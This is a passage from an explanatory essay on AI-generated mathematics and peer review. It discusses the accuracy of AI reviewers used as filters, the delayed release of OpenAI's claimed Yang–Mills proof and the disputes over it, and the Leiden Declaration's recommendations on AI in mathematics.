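If AI systems can write papers faster than people can review them, they might also help with the reviewing. Tao suggests that journals could use them as filters to flag papers with missing references, inadequate verification or an incoherent argument, much as they already use software to detect plagiarism. *Theorist Toolbox* reports that three checks together caught problems that writing out the proofs had not: an AI verifier that looked for counterexamples, numerical tests, and a reviewer with the power to reject.

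How accurate an AI reviewer needs to be depends on whether human referees check the papers it accepts. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers, of which 100 are sound, and its AI reviewer accepts 95% of the sound papers and 10% of the unsound ones. It will accept 95 sound papers and 90 unsound ones. If human referees then review the accepted papers, they read less than a fifth of the submissions and can still catch the 90 unsound papers. If the AI reviewer makes the final decision, nearly half of what the journal publishes will be unsound. In both cases, it rejects five sound papers that no human referee has read.

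Authors could also run a similar AI reviewer in private and revise a paper until it passes. The journal's AI reviewer would then add little, because the paper would already have been revised to pass much the same check. Using a different model helps less than it might seem, since language models share many errors.

The most useful measure of an AI reviewer's accuracy would be how often it accepts papers known to contain serious errors. Agreement with human referees' scores is less informative, because the AI and the referees may both be responding to good prose. Neither Tao nor *Theorist Toolbox* gives an error rate. An AI reviewer can also approve analyses that contradict each other. A reader told only that one of the football analyses had passed Bertran and colleagues' AI audit would not know that others had passed with different conclusions.

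Tao thinks that journals need human referees and that passing a filter is no substitute for mathematicians accepting a result and using it in their own work. *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* predicts that people will still propose handing refereeing over to machines, as they did with finding proofs. For now, the case for AI filters is much stronger than for AI referees, because human readers can correct a filter's false acceptances.

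### A proof that five physicists saw first

Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, quotes OpenAI's account of its Yang–Mills proof in his blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop*. The model produced the proof on 9 September 2026, and OpenAI held it back until the Lean version was ready on 16 October because the work was so long and complex. When the company announced the result on 26 October, it gave the 1,147-page manuscript only to an appointed committee of five physicists led by David Gross. Everyone else had to rely on the committee's judgment.

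The committee had good reason to be cautious. Hindustan Times reports that its members wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. They later said that they had neither expected nor asked for the claim, and felt responsible for checking it before passing it on. Results released without such checks may have to be withdrawn, as OpenAI had to do within a day with three of its October manuscripts.

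The main objection is that OpenAI had already announced the result. The committee compared its role to that of the moderators at arXiv, a website where scientists post papers. A commenter on one of Woit's posts replied that a fair comparison would be moderators who published titles and abstracts but withheld the papers. A group of mathematicians that OpenAI had set up to advise it on releasing results also called for the details to be released immediately. According to NPR, the company had said from the start that this group would have no say in how fast it pursued new results.

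On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean code. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that the physicists had checked whether the code matched the problem, but did "not claim to fully understand" the manuscript. Others therefore relied on the physicists mainly for what the theorem meant, and could now examine that themselves.

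Woit did so and disagreed, arguing in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI proved only a weak form of existence, which the official statement of the prize problem specifically excludes. This kind of proof shows that a series of approximations must have a limit, but reveals little about that limit. For example, a theorem guarantees that some selection of terms from the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on settles to a limit, but the limit can be 0 or 1 depending on the selection. Such an argument meets the requirements of the prize problem only if the proof also establishes properties of the limit, such as the mass gap (roughly, that the theory has no massless particles).

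The rule that Woit quotes supports him if he has described the theorem correctly. But Mint reports that the committee judged the proof to settle the existence half of the problem. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement, called it a "very important milestone". Specialists can settle this disagreement by comparing the code with the problem, but they had to wait for the code to be made public, two weeks after the announcement.

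Withholding the manuscript achieved little once the code was public. Woit says that within hours other groups were using AI agents to write their own explanations from the code. The committee released the manuscript about a month after the announcement, acknowledging the controversy over its decision. The release, which Woit describes in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, let him examine OpenAI's further claim of a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the standard theory of particles and forces. He objects that the model in the manuscript has no Higgs field, an essential part of that theory. The committee's assessment of this claim was still highly incomplete, so its approval of the pure Yang–Mills result doesn't cover the claim.

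### The Leiden Declaration

By then mathematicians had already proposed standards for such cases. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) grew out of a conference in the Netherlands in September 2025. Portegies convened the group that wrote it, the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 4,400 people have signed it. Several of its recommendations concern review:

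| Recommendation | How it helps | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Authors disclose their AI tools and computing resources | Referees know how the authors produced the paper | It doesn't explicitly ask for the number of failed attempts |
| Authors give complete references and, where feasible, formal proofs | Referees have less to check by hand | The formal statement may be wrong |
| Human authors alone are responsible for correctness | Someone has to answer for errors | The authors may not be able to judge the proof |
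| Mathematical organisations consider requiring human descriptions of the main arguments | Readers can learn from the result | The description may not match the checked code, as with Navier–Stokes |
| Mathematicians keep publishing in peer-reviewed outlets | Press releases don't replace scrutiny | Referees get even more work |

The unit distance result nearly met these standards, apart from the missing references. OpenAI published the proof with an explanation by outside experts. The Yang–Mills announcement had a formal proof and outside reviewers, but for its first two weeks other mathematicians had only the company's description.

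The Declaration says many journals and publishers already have guidelines on disclosing AI tools, and it urges professional organisations to develop rules for both authors and reviewers. It doesn't bind journals. Referees should follow their publisher's policy on AI. If the policy allows AI and they use it, they should say how and take responsibility for their recommendations.

Tao proposes a stricter rule. Authors should not publish a result unless they show that they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it, even if a proof assistant has verified the proof. An editor could apply this rule without reading the whole paper, and it tests an ability that authors can't fake with AI-written prose. But this rule for publication is a poor guide to what readers should believe. Alpöge could not have given such a talk about every part of his Riemann proof in November 2026, when mathematicians already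 had good reason to think it was correct.
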